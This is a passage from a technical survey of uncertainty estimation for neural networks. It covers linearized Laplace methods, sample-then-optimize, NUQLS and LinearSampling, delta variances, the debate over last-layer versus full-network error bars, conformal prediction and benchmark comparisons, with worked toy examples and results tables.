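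The formula contains $\Sigma$, but $z$ can be found without computing it, by gradient descent on small batches of data, as in ordinary training. The random targets make this harder, because the inputs don't predict them and the gradients vary a lot between batches. Antorán and colleagues therefore set the targets in the first term to zero and replace $\theta_0$ in the second with $\theta_0 + S_0\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n$. The solution is the same, but the randomness is now in a term whose gradient doesn't depend on the batch. This always makes the gradients less noisy at the start of training. Near the end, it does so only if the prior is strong enough relative to the curvature.

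The determinant in the marginal likelihood also takes too much computation for a large network, but the same draws can be used to tune the prior precision $\lambda$ without it. If $G$ is the curvature from the training data, the average of $z^\top G z$ over the draws estimates the number of directions that the data determine well. The algorithm divides this number by the squared length of the weights that minimize the linearized model's loss to get a new $\lambda$, then draws new samples and repeats. For the one-weight model with a single training point $x=1$, $y=2$, it converges to $\lambda = 1/3$, the value that maximizes the marginal likelihood. It is not guaranteed to converge for classification.

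A prediction takes one Jacobian-vector product per draw, whereas writing out the Jacobian for a network with 1,000 classes would take 1,000 backward passes. Antorán and colleagues found that far fewer draws than classes are enough, and they applied the method to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and to an image-reconstruction network with 251,000 outputs. The method is still slow because each draw requires fitting the whole training set and each update of $\lambda$ requires new draws.

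### NUQLS: perturb the weights and train again

NUQLS, the method from the previous section (Wilson et al., 2025), needs no random targets or prior penalty. It starts each copy of the linearized model at the trained weights plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\gamma$, then runs gradient descent until the copy fits the original training data again.

It may seem that retraining would simply undo the noise. It doesn't, because of the form of the gradient:

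$$\nabla_w L = \sum_n J(x_n)^\top g_n$$

where $g_n$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs for example $n$. Every step of gradient descent moves the weights along a combination of the training Jacobians. These Jacobians stay fixed because the model is linear in its weights. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the noise that is perpendicular to all of them. This part has no effect on the training outputs, but it can change the outputs for other inputs.

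In the toy network, the trained weights are $a=1$ and $b=2$. Suppose the noise adds 0.3 to $a$ and subtracts 0.1 from $b$. This change is the sum of $(0.2, 0.1)$, which is parallel to the training Jacobian $(2, 1)$, and $(0.1, -0.2)$, which is perpendicular to it. Gradient descent removes the first part and leaves the second, so the weights end at $a=1.1$ and $b=1.8$. The linearized output at the training point is $2a+b-2 = 2$, as before. For the unfamiliar input with the Jacobian $(1,-2)$, the output has risen by 0.5.

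If the original network fits its training data exactly, the final weights of a copy that starts with noise $z$ are

$$w^* = \hat{w} + (I - J_X^{+} J_X)\,z$$

$J_X$ stacks the Jacobians of all the training examples, and $J_X^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse for matrices that aren't square. The matrix in brackets removes the part of $z$ that affects the training outputs. In the toy network, the variance is 0 at the training point and $5\gamma^2$ at the unfamiliar input. All the uncertainty is in the direction that a one-dimensional active subspace discards.

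The proof that the copies are draws from a posterior requires the training Jacobians to be linearly independent, so the network needs at least as many weights as there are training outputs. It also requires the loss to be strictly convex in the outputs and to have a minimum. With squared loss, the copies are then exact draws from the posterior of a Gaussian process that has the neural tangent kernel and no observation noise.

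A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 has about 23 million weights and 500,000 training outputs, so there are directions in weight space that leave every training output unchanged. On ImageNet, the training outputs outnumber the weights by 50 to 1, and there may be no such direction. Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out that for many modern datasets and networks, some directions hardly affect the training outputs, and stopping gradient descent early leaves the noise in those directions mostly intact.

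With squared loss, each step multiplies the noise in a direction by $1-\eta c$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. After 100 steps, about 0.003% of the noise remains if $\eta c$ is 0.1, and 99% remains if it is 0.0001. The width of the error bars therefore depends on when the engineer stops training, as well as on $\gamma$.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, doesn't meet the conditions. If the model can classify all its training data correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so it never reaches a minimum. The perpendicular part of the noise still remains, because the argument for this depends only on the form of the gradient. But nobody has proved where the rest of the noise ends up, or that the copies follow any particular posterior. In 2025, Wilson and colleagues relied on experiments for cross-entropy and suggested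 stopping training early when the loss has no minimum.

Their 2026 algorithm, LinearSampling, avoids the problem by training each copy to reproduce the original network's scores with squared loss. The copies are then draws from a noise-free Gaussian process centered on the original network, provided that the weights can move in some directions without changing any of the training outputs. LinearSampling treats the scores for every training image as exact observations, whereas in the Laplace posterior, confidently classified training images hardly narrow the error bars.

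The copies start close to a solution, so they need much less training than new networks would, and they can train in parallel. With LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, NUQLS took 106 seconds, compared with 2,845 for a deep ensemble. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, sampling over the full network and making predictions took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory on one H100, a data-center processor. The number of copies limits precision. With ten copies and Gaussian outputs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter.

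### Variance formulas that need one gradient

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, apply the linearized model's expression, a gradient times a matrix times the same gradient, to any quantity computed from a network's outputs. Suppose a network gives a patient a 95% chance of surviving the next year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of surviving ten years is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The derivative of the ten-year chance with respect to the yearly chance is $10 \times 0.95^9 = 6.3$, so the ten-year chance has a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. Software can differentiate through the network and the ten-year calculation together, and the same matrix works for every quantity.

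In the simplest version, the matrix requires no extra computation. The popular training algorithm Adam already keeps a running average $\nu_i$ of the squared gradient for each weight. With $\Delta_i$ as the derivative of the chosen quantity with respect to weight $i$, and $N$ training examples, the delta variance is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\nu_i + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Like other diagonal methods, this one ignores correlations. A problem specific to this method is that if a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradients of the loss approach zero and $v$ depends mainly on $\epsilon$.

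Schmitt and colleagues tested delta variances on GraphCast, a weather model that predicts six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict further ahead. They retrained a smaller version on a coarser grid and estimated uncertainty for quantities such as rainfall and wind power in six capital cities. Ensembles gave the best estimates on average, but delta variances were similar in quality and took the least computation. The tests don't show whether the raw error bars had the right width, because two of the three measures don't depend on the error bars' overall scale, and Schmitt and colleagues rescaled them on validation data for the third.

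Some delta variances can be interpreted without a posterior. With one choice of matrix, the formula approximates how much a prediction would vary if an engineer left out one training example at a time and retrained the network. Nodet and George use two estimators of this kind. The first, Ho, assumes that all the labels are equally noisy. The second, HeC3, unlike the standard Laplace formula, weights each training example by its own squared error, so it gives wider error bars to predictions that depend on poorly fitted examples.

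To test the estimators, Nodet and George randomly relabeled one group of training pictures and removed another. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified test pictures from the relabeled group almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits and 0.99 for clothing. This suggests that a high ratio is a reason to clean the labels rather than collect more data. Detecting the removed group was harder, and each estimator alone had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.80. One reason may be that both estimators measure how predictions would change with different training data. If an input's Jacobian is perpendicular to all the training Jacobians, changing the training labels doesn't affect its linearized prediction, so both formulas give zero, while the Laplace variance equals the full prior variance.

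On CIFAR-10, HeC3 distinguished correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 0.86 for a ResNet, compared with 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. For a vision transformer, the scores were 0.75 for HeC3 and 0.80 for the ensemble. The linearized estimates took minutes to compute, while the ensemble took hours. Nodet and George derived both estimators for regression, so the support for using them in classification comes from these experiments.

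### Software

Daxberger and colleagues' `laplace` library adds error bars to a trained PyTorch network in a few lines of code. By default, it treats only the last layer as uncertain, uses KFAC for the curvature and chooses the prior by marginal likelihood, but users can request a full-network posterior. Weber and colleagues' `laplax` works with JAX, another framework for neural networks. At its 2025 release, it offered full, diagonal and low-rank covariances but had no built-in KFAC. Wilson and colleagues' PyTorch package, also called *LinearSampling*, can draw samples for the full network or for the last layer alone.

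| Approach | What it keeps | Main cost for 25.6 million weights | Largest network in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, including simple delta variances | One variance per weight | 100 megabytes | Reduced GraphCast |
| KFAC and EKFAC | Correlations within each layer, in factored form | 21 megabytes for the final layer | BERT, a language model |
| Low rank | Curvature in a few directions, prior variance elsewhere | 5 gigabytes for 50 directions | Small tanh network |
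| Active subspace | Variance in a few directions, none elsewhere | 5 gigabytes for 50 directions | Molecule generator, 1.6 million weights |
| ELLA | A short list of features for each input | Computing the features, then inverting a small matrix | Vision transformer |
| Sample-then-optimize | Draws from the full posterior | One training run per draw | ResNet-50, about 25 million weights |
| NUQLS and LinearSampling | Draws from a noise-free posterior | One short training run per draw | GPT-2, 124 million weights |

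## Is it enough to treat only the last layer as uncertain?

The earlier layers of a network turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer multiplies these by weights and adds up the results. Last-layer linearization keeps the earlier weights at their trained values and treats only the final ones as uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg describe last-layer versions as the most practical form of the Laplace approximation, and newer methods such as *CLAPS* (2025), which computes prediction intervals, build on them. Last-layer methods need so much less computation that there would be little reason to treat all the weights as uncertain if the error bars were equally good.

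### A linear model on fixed features

If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features and $w_L$ the final weights, the network's output is

$$f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w_L$$

The network's output is already linear in the last-layer weights $w_L$, so the Taylor expansion is exact. The Jacobian is $\phi(x)$, which an ordinary forward pass computes. Weights drawn from the posterior give the same predictions in the original network as in the linearized model, so the mismatch that reduced accuracy to 21.7% in Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test can't occur.

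With the same prior variance for every final weight, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the features:

$$k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$$

Researchers call this the conjugate kernel. The full network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the conjugate kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers.

The toy network $b\cdot\text{ReLU}(ax)$ from the earlier sections has one final weight, $b$, and one feature, $\text{ReLU}(x)$. With a prior variance of 1, the last-layer variance at the training point was 1/2, compared with 5/6 for the full network.

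A wider prior fixes this. With a prior variance of 5 for $b$, the last-layer variance is 5/6 at $x=1$ and equals the full network's variance at every positive $x$. They match because the derivative $2x$ is always twice the derivative $x$, which makes the NTK exactly five times the conjugate kernel.

Larger networks don't generally have such a fixed ratio. Suppose the toy network has a second input, so that it computes $b\cdot\text{ReLU}(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. It might measure a streak that appears only in images from a new scanner. Weight decay would shrink $a_2$ to zero, and the final feature would then not depend on $x_2$ at all. The table gives the variance of the output after one training point at $(1,0)$:

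| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Full network | Only $b$ uncertain, prior variance 1 | Only $b$ uncertain, prior variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| (3, 0) | 7.50 | 4.50 | 7.50 |
| (1, 1) | 4.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The full network's error bars widen when the streak appears, because the data never constrained $a_2$. The last-layer model gives the same variance with and without the streak, and no choice of prior changes that. Any two inputs with the same final features get the same last-layer error bars, however different the inputs are.

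### Confidence far from the data

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to think the last layer might be enough. Earlier work had shown that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers. Once the multiplier is large enough, the network is linear along that path, so its score keeps growing.

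A Gaussian over the final weights prevents this in a classifier with two classes. The standard deviation of the score eventually grows at the same rate as the score itself, so their ratio levels off. Using the same sigmoid approximation as earlier sections, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most

$$\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\hat{w}_L\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,s_{\min}}}\right)$$

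where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the final weights in any direction. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights.

The bound is below 100%, but it may be far above 50%. For a single weight of 2 with variance 1/2, as in the toy network, it is 98.9%. If more data reduce the variance to 0.01, the bound rounds to 100%. The theorem also covers only inputs scaled toward infinity, so it doesn't apply to a scan from an unfamiliar machine, which has pixel values in the normal range.

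In experiments with two-class image tasks, Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on images of random noise multiplied by 100. The plain networks' average confidence on these images was at least 98.8%, compared with 51% to 68% for versions that treated only the last layer as uncertain. Confidence on familiar images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for handwritten digits, although the predicted classes stayed the same. The test favored the last-layer versions, because the researchers had chosen the prior variance partly to give low confidence on noise images.

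The theorem doesn't extend to more than two classes, and the results with more classes were mixed. When a network trained on all ten digits was given noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer version was 99.9% confident, while a version with uncertainty in every layer, using KFAC, was 55.6% confident. On CIFAR-10 the last-layer version did better, with 17.4% confidence against 61.8%.

The two versions were much closer on real unfamiliar images, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits. Across eight pairs of datasets, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.024. The last-layer version took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, and the all-layer version took 151 seconds. KFAC ignores correlations between layers, though, so the last-layer version wasn't compared with a full-network posterior that includes them.

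### The case against last-layer error bars

Critics of last-layer methods disagree about what is wrong with them. Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, attribute the problem to the features. They studied models that learn the features and the final layer's prior together by maximizing the marginal likelihood. These models have so many adjustable weights that the features overfit. Nearly every function the features can still express stays close to the mean prediction, so the error bars between data points are too narrow.

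Their remedy changes how the network learns its earlier weights but still keeps them fixed after training. It adds a penalty when the model's uncertainty about how fast its output changes with its input is too low. This encourages more varied features, which allow different settings of the final weights to differ more in their predictions away from the data.

They tested this on datasets with gaps in the training data. The table gives the NLL (lower is better) for tanh networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and on Sarcos, a robot-arm dataset, with a standard Gaussian process for comparison:

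| Method | Carbon dioxide | Sarcos |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.1 | 121 |
| Last layer | 8.4 | 403 |
| Last layer with the new penalty | 2.5 | 170 |
| Gaussian process | 4.5 | 5.1 |

On Sarcos, the ordinary last-layer model did worse than a plain network, partly because its predictions were less accurate. On four standard datasets without deliberate gaps, its NLL was never more than 0.7 above the Gaussian process's, so most of the problem would not have shown up on ordinary test sets. The new penalty helped a great deal with only the final weights treated as uncertain, but the Sarcos score remained very poor. These results don't carry over directly to a downloaded network, whose features usually come from ordinary training.

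Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, make a more general objection. They hold that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the uncertainty in earlier layers, whatever the training method. Their solution adds an estimate of the missing part to the final layer's prior. It has three steps:

1. For each training example, compute the final features and the derivatives with respect to all the earlier weights.
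2. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts those derivatives from the features, by least squares.
3. Replace the final layer's prior covariance $I$ with $I + A^\top A$.

In the toy network, the derivative with respect to $a$ is twice the feature, so $A=2$ and the new prior variance is $1+2^2=5$, the value that reproduces the full network's error bars. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the new error bars are never narrower than those of a standard last layer with prior covariance $I$, because $A^\top A$ can only add variance.

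The enriched last layer did better than the plain one throughout the tests. Its NLL was lower on all five regression datasets, for example 3.10 instead of 3.39 for concrete strength. With models trained on red wines, the AUROC for using the error bars to detect white wines rose from 0.88 to 0.96. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.029.

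They also tested decision-making, using an agent that must try uncertain options to find a rare high reward. Regret measures how much the agent loses by not always choosing the best option, here relative to choosing at random. In the hardest version of the task, regret fell from 55.8 to 21.8. An agent with error bars that are too narrow stops exploring too early, so underestimating uncertainty directly increases regret.

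These comparisons show that a better prior for the final layer helps, but they leave out the full network, so they don't measure how much uncertainty the final layer still misses. The enriched error bars still depend on the input only through its final features. In the example with the streak, the method again gives a prior variance of 5, and its variance at $(1,1)$ is 0.83 instead of 4.83.

### What the marginal likelihood can tell us

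Wilson and colleagues compared linearized models of the last layer and the full network, first in theory and then in experiments. They knew of only one earlier direct comparison, on a toy regression problem.

The theory compares models by the negative log marginal likelihood of the training data per example, so lower is better. It covers randomly initialized networks in a limit where the width of every layer and the number of training examples grow together at fixed ratios. It assumes that the labels are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to the inputs.

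With such labels, the best any model can do on average is predict a Gaussian with the correct variance, which scores about 1.42. Both models reach this score when the widths far exceed the number of examples, provided the assumed noise variance is below 1 and the prior precision is right. Only the full network can reach it when the number of examples far exceeds the widths.

The last-layer model fails there because it has too few features to explain more than a negligible share of the variation in the labels, so the noise term has to account for almost all of it. With an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the model's score is 4.8, and with 0.01 it is 48.6. The full network avoids this because, in the limit, its earlier layers add a term to the kernel that acts like extra noise, and the right prior precision brings the total variance to 1.

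Many real networks have far more training examples than final features. For ResNet-50, ImageNet has about 625 training images per final feature. Wilson and colleagues therefore checked whether the full network kept its advantage after training. They trained small networks on artificial data, images and standard regression datasets, then recalculated the marginal likelihood with the trained network's output as the prior mean. In these tests, the last layer had the higher marginal likelihood.

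This closes the gap, but it isn't good evidence about error bars. Once the network fits its training data, the residuals vanish and the score depends on the determinant of the kernel matrix, so smaller kernels score better. The NTK is the last layer's conjugate kernel plus a nonnegative term. With equal noise and prior precision, as in most of these tests, the last-layer model therefore always scores at least as well as the full NTK model.

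In the toy network, with a prior variance of 1, the score is 1.81 for the full network and 1.27 for the last layer, where lower is better. The full network has the same error bars as a last layer with a prior variance of 5, so the last layer scores better only because its prior is narrower.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that, because of their assumptions, their theory doesn't apply directly to trained networks on realistic data. An existing result extends the theory to certain two-layer networks trained in small steps, but it doesn't cover the usual training algorithms. Their experiments therefore support their case more strongly than their theory does.

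### Full network against last layer

The experiments used LinearSampling, which perturbs copies of the linearized model and retrains them. Treating only the last layer as uncertain gave a lower average NLL than treating the full network as uncertain on seven of nine regression datasets. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception was a dataset of songs, where the average NLL was 0.40 for the last layer and 0.65 for the full network.

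Wilson and colleagues used held-out data to tune the width of the error bars separately for each of the two models. In the toy network, this kind of tuning would remove the difference between 1/2 and 5/6, so their results are compatible with Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' finding that last-layer error bars can be too narrow.

The image experiments measured how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separates correct predictions from mistakes and from predictions on unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROCs and computing time for ResNet-50 networks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

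| Training images | Mistakes, full | Mistakes, last layer | Unfamiliar, full | Unfamiliar, last layer | Time, full | Time, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 8 minutes | 34 seconds |
| House numbers | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 92 minutes | 5 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 7 minutes | 33 seconds |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 | 22 hours | 11 hours |

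Neither model is consistently better, and the choice of score can change which one does better. With mutual information instead of variance, the full network is better at detecting unfamiliar images for CIFAR-100 (0.887 against 0.878), and the last layer is better for ImageNet (0.918 against 0.895).

Four more tests used smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Across all eight tests, the last layer was better at detecting mistakes in five, whether the score was variance or mutual information. The full network was better at detecting unfamiliar images in six tests with variance and seven with mutual information. Eight tests that share datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect results in this direction if the final features discard some of what makes an image unfamiliar.

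On unfamiliar images, the full network's largest leads over the last layer, between 3% and 6%, were with LeNet-5, the smallest network. With the settings that Wilson and colleagues used, the last layer also took slightly longer than the full network in both LeNet-5 tests. There may therefore be little reason to leave out the earlier layers in small networks.

The savings were much larger for the film-review classifier based on GPT-2:

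| Model | AUROC for detecting mistakes | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The uncertainties are standard deviations over five runs. Wilson and colleagues report no statistical difference, but five runs are too few to rule out a useful one. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the full network's advantage is about −0.01 to 0.05. The test also covered only mistakes on ordinary film reviews, not unfamiliar kinds of text.

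### Does the uncertainty lie in how the network uses its features?

Wilson and colleagues infer from the similar results that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. The toy network is a counterexample. The weight $a$ determines the feature, and $b$ determines how the network uses it. Before any data, $a$ contributes four-fifths of the full network's variance, yet a last-layer model with a wider prior on $b$ gives exactly the same error bars. A last-layer model can therefore perform as well as the full network even if most of the uncertainty is in the features.

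Something similar may have happened in the image tests. In seven of the eight, the random noise that Wilson and colleagues added to the final weights had a standard deviation 10 to 100 times as large in the last-layer model as in the full-network one. This larger noise may have made up for uncertainty that the full-network model spreads over all its layers.

Both models also start from the same trained network. Full-network linearization lets the features change, but only in ways that the derivatives at the trained weights describe. Another training run might have learned quite different features, and neither model includes that possibility, so their agreement can't show that the features are certain.

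The sampling method also treats the training outputs as free of noise, which Wilson and colleagues list as a limitation. In the example with the streak, a noise-free observation at $(1,0)$ determines $b$ exactly, so the last-layer variance is zero for every input. The full network, with a prior variance of 1, still gives a variance of 4 at $(1,1)$.

A network with far more training examples than final features would have the same problem unless some features were redundant. Wilson and colleagues found that many combinations of features were nearly redundant in their trained networks. Early stopping preserves noise in those combinations, so the last-layer error bars in these tests depend partly on when training stopped. A model that includes observation noise wouldn't need early stopping and might change the result of the comparison.

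For a large network, treating only the last layer as uncertain is still a reasonable place to start, because it takes little compute and did about as well on most of the tests. The main danger is an input that is unfamiliar in a way the final features don't reflect. A hospital could check for this by collecting scans from several machines the network wasn't trained on and comparing the two kinds of error bars on the scans the network misreads.

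## How good are the estimates compared with other methods?

Linearized methods usually take much less computation than the strongest alternatives. The quality of their uncertainty estimates depends on how they are used. In an independent test on ImageNet, for example, a last-layer Laplace approximation greatly improved calibration but was no better than a plain network at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones.

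### The main alternatives

Deep ensembles are the usual standard of comparison. The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights, so they tend to end up at different peaks of the posterior, whereas a Laplace approximation describes the area around just one peak. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles often have five members and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Five members require five training runs and five times the storage of a single network. The advantage of ensembles shrinks once researchers calibrate the individual networks.

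Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It randomly switches off units at prediction time as well as during training, runs each input through the network several times and measures how much the outputs vary. A drawback is that the dropout rate affects both how the network learns and how wide the error bars are.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training a trained network, records its weights as it trains, and fits a Gaussian to them. Like the Laplace approximation, it covers a single peak of the posterior, but the Gaussian's shape comes from the training path instead of the curvature of the loss.

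Markov chain Monte Carlo takes many random steps through weight space, designed so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With enough steps, it samples from the true posterior without assuming a Gaussian shape. Foong and colleagues used one version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the reference method in their tests.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate. To get 90% ranges from a regression model, we set aside 99 labeled examples and compute the model's absolute error on each. The range for each new prediction then extends above and below it by the 90th smallest error.

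This works if the new example and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the range. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its ranges will be wide.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over all inputs. If 90% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine and 10% from a new one, the ranges could contain the truth for 95% of the old machine's scans and only 45% of the new one's, and the overall rate would still be 90%. If the new machine arrives after calibration, the guarantee no longer holds, because the new scans are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

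Conformal prediction also leaves open which inputs should get wider ranges, and a Laplace variance can help decide this. *CLAPS* divides each calibration error by $\sqrt{v(x)}$, where

$$v(x) = h^2(x) + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$$

Here $h^2(x)$ is the noise variance that the network predicts for the input, and the second term is the last-layer Laplace variance. The method then multiplies $\sqrt{v(x)}$ by a single factor, chosen from the calibration errors, to get the range for a new input. This factor corrects the overall size of the range, so errors in the prior precision affect it less.

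The gains were small. Across eight real datasets, 89.8% of the ranges contained the true value, close to the 90% target. The ranges were on average 1.3% narrower than ranges based on the noise variance alone. For the 20% of test cases with features farthest from the training data, the average width barely changed and coverage rose by about half a percentage point.

### Tests by the developers of NUQLS

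Wilson and colleagues compared NUQLS, which perturbs and retrains copies of the linearized model, with several of these methods in 2025. The table gives their results for Protein, a regression dataset. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Typical prediction error | NLL | Calibration error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUQLS | 0.623 | 0.209 | 0.002 | 1.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.741 | 0.203 | 0.011 | 1,015 |
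| Linearized Laplace with KFAC | 0.640 | 0.458 | 0.002 | 9.5 |
| SWAG | 0.730 | 0.187 | 0.002 | 469 |

NUQLS had about the same negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the ensemble in roughly 1/750 of the time. On two smaller datasets, the ensemble had the better NLL for a robot arm (−0.91 against −0.80) and the worse NLL for energy efficiency (−1.65 against −2.40). The comparison of calibration errors somewhat favors NUQLS, because Wilson and colleagues chose the width of its error bars to minimize this kind of error on held-out data.

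The time savings are smaller for an engineer who still has to train the network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, training the original network took 257 seconds. Including that training time, NUQLS took about an eighth as long as the ensemble.

The next table shows results for the same small network design on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. AUROC measures how well the entropy of the averaged prediction separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

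| Method | Digits, ECE | Digits, AUROC | Clothing, ECE | Clothing, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.008 | 0.888 | 0.006 | 0.840 |
| NUQLS | 0.003 | 0.930 | 0.005 | 0.904 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.932 | 0.013 | 0.876 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.873 | 0.026 | 0.856 |
| SWAG | 0.004 | 0.902 | 0.018 | 0.817 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.008 | 0.888 | 0.006 | 0.841 |

The last-layer Laplace approximation was no better than the plain network. Their scores were so similar that the approximation's Gaussian was probably too narrow to change the averaged probabilities. This may reflect the choice of prior more than the method. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig chose the prior differently, and their last-layer version considerably changed confidence on familiar digits.

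Wilson and colleagues developed NUQLS and also chose the settings for the methods they compared it with, so comparisons by researchers who aren't promoting their own method are stronger evidence.

### An independent benchmark on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, all with a ResNet-50. They applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer. Many of the methods produce a spread of predictions, which can be turned into a single score in different ways. They tried up to 14 of these ways and used the best one for each method and task.

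The Laplace approximation had the best calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was far lower than the plain network's, and so was that of temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number. Both methods use validation data. But they were only about as good as the plain network at telling correct predictions from mistakes, and most other methods were within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC. This is disappointing for deferral, because most of the benefit comes from ranking the risky cases correctly.

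Few methods beat the plain network at abstaining either. This test measured accuracy on the remaining images as the system withheld more and more of its uncertain predictions. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were considerably better at detecting mistakes but lost this advantage when abstaining, because they classified images less accurately.

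To test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each method could detect photographs corrupted by effects such as noise and blur. The best method, Mahalanobis, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. It was the only method trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

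They also checked whether the methods could separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The usual approach measures aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the individual predictions and epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information. For all 12 methods that produce a spread of predictions, the two measures had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 across images. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but judging by a related way of splitting the uncertainty, this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

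A hospital therefore couldn't rely on this split to tell a blurred scan from an unfamiliar scanner. Combining two methods looked more promising, because the plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

Much of the evidence for linearized models comes from CIFAR-10 or smaller datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests on CIFAR-10, and for nine of 13 tasks the methods ranked substantially differently on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less.

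A newer benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) partly supports these findings. It also used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where a single plain network was hard to beat at deciding which predictions to withhold. On images very unlike ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed the single network. A spread over models may therefore be most useful for inputs far from the training data.

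### Using error bars to choose what to learn next

In active learning, a model picks the examples that people should label next. On two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that most methods did no better than picking examples at random. Total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty alone, even though epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data can reduce. They suspect that noisy examples near the boundary between classes are especially informative.

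Ensembles did best on CIFAR-10, largely because their predictions were more accurate. Variational Bayesian last layers came close with a single network. This method is related to the last-layer Laplace approximation and learns the spread of the last layer's weights during training.

Bayesian optimization is a similar test, in which a model's predictions and error bars determine where to search for the best value of an unknown function. The usual model is a Gaussian process with a simple, general-purpose kernel. Kristiadi and colleagues found that the linearized Laplace approximation matched or beat it on three problems. The hardest was to find a particular picture of a digit by adjusting 784 pixels. The ordinary Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while the linearized model found a close match in a few steps. Kristiadi and colleagues credit the network's more accurate predictions,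 so this result doesn't show that its error bars were better.

They also warn that far from the data, a ReLU network's error bars keep widening and its predictions can keep rising, so a search that favors wide error bars and high predictions may keep choosing more distant points. Limiting the search area reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### What each score rewards

Wilson and colleagues object to judging uncertainty by ECE or by the entropy of softmax outputs. They see a softmax probability as a point prediction, and propose measuring how much it could vary by taking the variance of the highest class probability across the sampled models. By this measure, NUQLS did as well as or better than the other methods, including ensembles, at separating correct predictions from mistakes and unfamiliar images.

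In the earlier example of two scans, the variance is zero for scan A, where both plausible models give a 50% chance of disease, and 0.20 for scan B, where they give 95% and 5%. This correctly indicates more epistemic uncertainty in scan B. But a diagnosis of scan A is also wrong half the time, and a system that deferred only when the variance was high would never refer it. We also can't use the new score to assess a plain network or temperature scaling, because neither produces a spread of predictions.

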